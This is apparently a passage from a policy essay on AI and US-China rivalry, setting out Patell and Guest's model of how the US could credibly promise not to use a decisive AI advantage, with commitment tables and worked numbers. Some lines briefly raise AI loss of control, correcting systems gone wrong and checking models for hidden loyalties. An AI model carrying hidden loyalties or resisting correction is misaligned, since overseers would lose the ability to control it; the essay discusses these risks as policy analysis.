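Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure a rival that feared such dominance. By restraint they mean that the United States would keep developing AI but commit itself never to use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think this commitment could make a preventive attack less likely, so it would serve American interests even if Americans cared nothing for China's.

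Such a promise has to hold after the United States has become far more powerful, when a penalty that seems large today might seem trivial. It also has to hold if the country's leaders or their aims change. A rival may fear that even well-meaning leaders would become more aggressive once they could dominate others.

A simplified version of Patell and Guest's model shows why most gestures of goodwill would fail to reassure China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government. That government would gladly give up 20 on a gesture today to keep China from attacking first. The 20 would be gone whatever it did later, so it would still gain 100 by breaking its word. If it instead lost 20 only when it broke its word, it would still come out 80 ahead. The penalty would have to be at least 100 to remove the temptation.

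A government that breaks a public promise loses its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit them. Other countries would have little power to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest therefore look for stronger commitments, which require a government to give up more.

| Commitment | What the United States would give up | Main weakness |
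|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Almost nothing | An aggressive government would offer them too |
| Rules in AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Some military freedom | Developers could remove the rules, and users might get round them |
| A larger role for Congress before a first strike | Some of the president's speed and discretion | A short or secret operation might escape the law |
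| AI chips kept in another country | The chips, if it broke its promise | It might seize them back or no longer need them |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Part of its ability to attack | Rivals would have to check most of its arsenal |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets after a first strike | Some control over its own defences | A rival might fake the signal that triggers it |

Patell and Guest think the United States could begin on the first three fairly soon, though each would have to be drafted carefully. A 2014 bill to give Congress a larger say in starting wars covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might miss an AI-directed attack that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour. Congress would also need to tighten the rules on covert action, which can allow a president to tell only eight of its members about an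 operation for as long as "extraordinary circumstances" last.

Storing chips abroad is more speculative, but it avoids one problem with an ordinary deposit. If another country returned the deposit on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack. Chips could stay abroad indefinitely because American companies could still use them over the internet. The host country could destroy them if the United States broke its word.

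Some commitments could backfire. Announcing limits on AI weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were close. If every AI system had to pass a rule on to its successors, that rule would have to resist change, but safety researchers want to be able to correct a system that has gone wrong.

The United States would not have to remove all of China's doubts about its intentions. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival compares the damage from attacking now with the damage from being dominated later. If these are 30 and 100, the rival should wait as long as it puts the chance of domination below 30 per cent. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use it. The combined chance is 24 per cent, so the rival waits. If AI progress raised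 the first two figures to 90 per cent each, the combined chance would rise to 65 per cent. To keep the rival from attacking, the United States would then have to persuade it that the chance of the advantage being used was below 37 per cent.

Patell and Guest therefore expect reassurance to be most useful while a rival is still uncertain, and very difficult once the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. This is a good reason for the United States to start reassuring rivals early.

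The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made such commitments less believable. An AI model with a rule protecting other countries' sovereignty would have to refuse some military orders. The Pentagon has punished Anthropic over two narrower restrictions, and an appeals court has accepted that built-in restrictions can make a model a security risk. Companies could hardly offer the rule on their own after that, so it would have to come from the government.

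### Comparing two possible leaders

Defenders of competition have a strong reply, which is that the United States only has to be more trustworthy than China, because the alternative to an American lead may be a Chinese one. Critics who reject an American lead because of Trump's conduct would need to explain why Xi would do better. American courts still rule against the government, newspapers still criticise it, and the president has to leave office. Even though the American score is falling, it is better for a country that scores 81 to hold dangerous power than for one that scores 9.

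Many people in other countries seem to make a similar comparison, though with little enthusiasm for either side. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries, including the United States, in spring 2025. A median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 per cent for China and 53 per cent for the European Union. The question was about regulation, so the answers are only indirect evidence of who people would prefer to lead in AI. Even close allies have reasons to be wary. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a fellow NATO member.

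The reply makes a good case for preferring the United States if one of the two countries must dominate, but it doesn't show that either must. A balance in which neither could dominate the other might be better than dominance by either. Suppose someone rates Chinese dominance at 20 out of 100, American dominance without limits at 60 and a lasting balance at 75. A race that America had a 70 per cent chance of winning would be worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48, before counting the danger of war or loss of control. If a failed balance always ended in Chinese dominance, trying for a balance would be better than racing if it had at least a 51 per cent chance of lasting. If a failed balance were equally likely to end in American or Chinese dominance, a 23 per cent chance would be enough.

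Advocates of racing can answer that a balance would not last, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI did most of the research. They may be right, but that is a claim about how AI will develop, and the superiority of American government is not evidence for it.

The United States could also keep its lead and limit what anyone may do with it. Some of the limits that would reassure China would also protect Americans. Congress could more easily prevent a secret first strike or a coup if it knew what the most capable military systems could do. Developers could forbid their AI to help overthrow any lawful government, foreign or American, and outside inspectors could check it for hidden loyalties. If the army bought its AI from several suppliers, no single executive could control all of it.

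These limits apply to the use of AI, so the United States could adopt most of them without slowing AI development. Anyone who wants America to lead because it is a democracy has reason to support them, since they would preserve the constraints that make its lead safer than China's. But the government would have to give up some freedom of action, and it has spent most of 2026 fighting a supplier that asked for much less.
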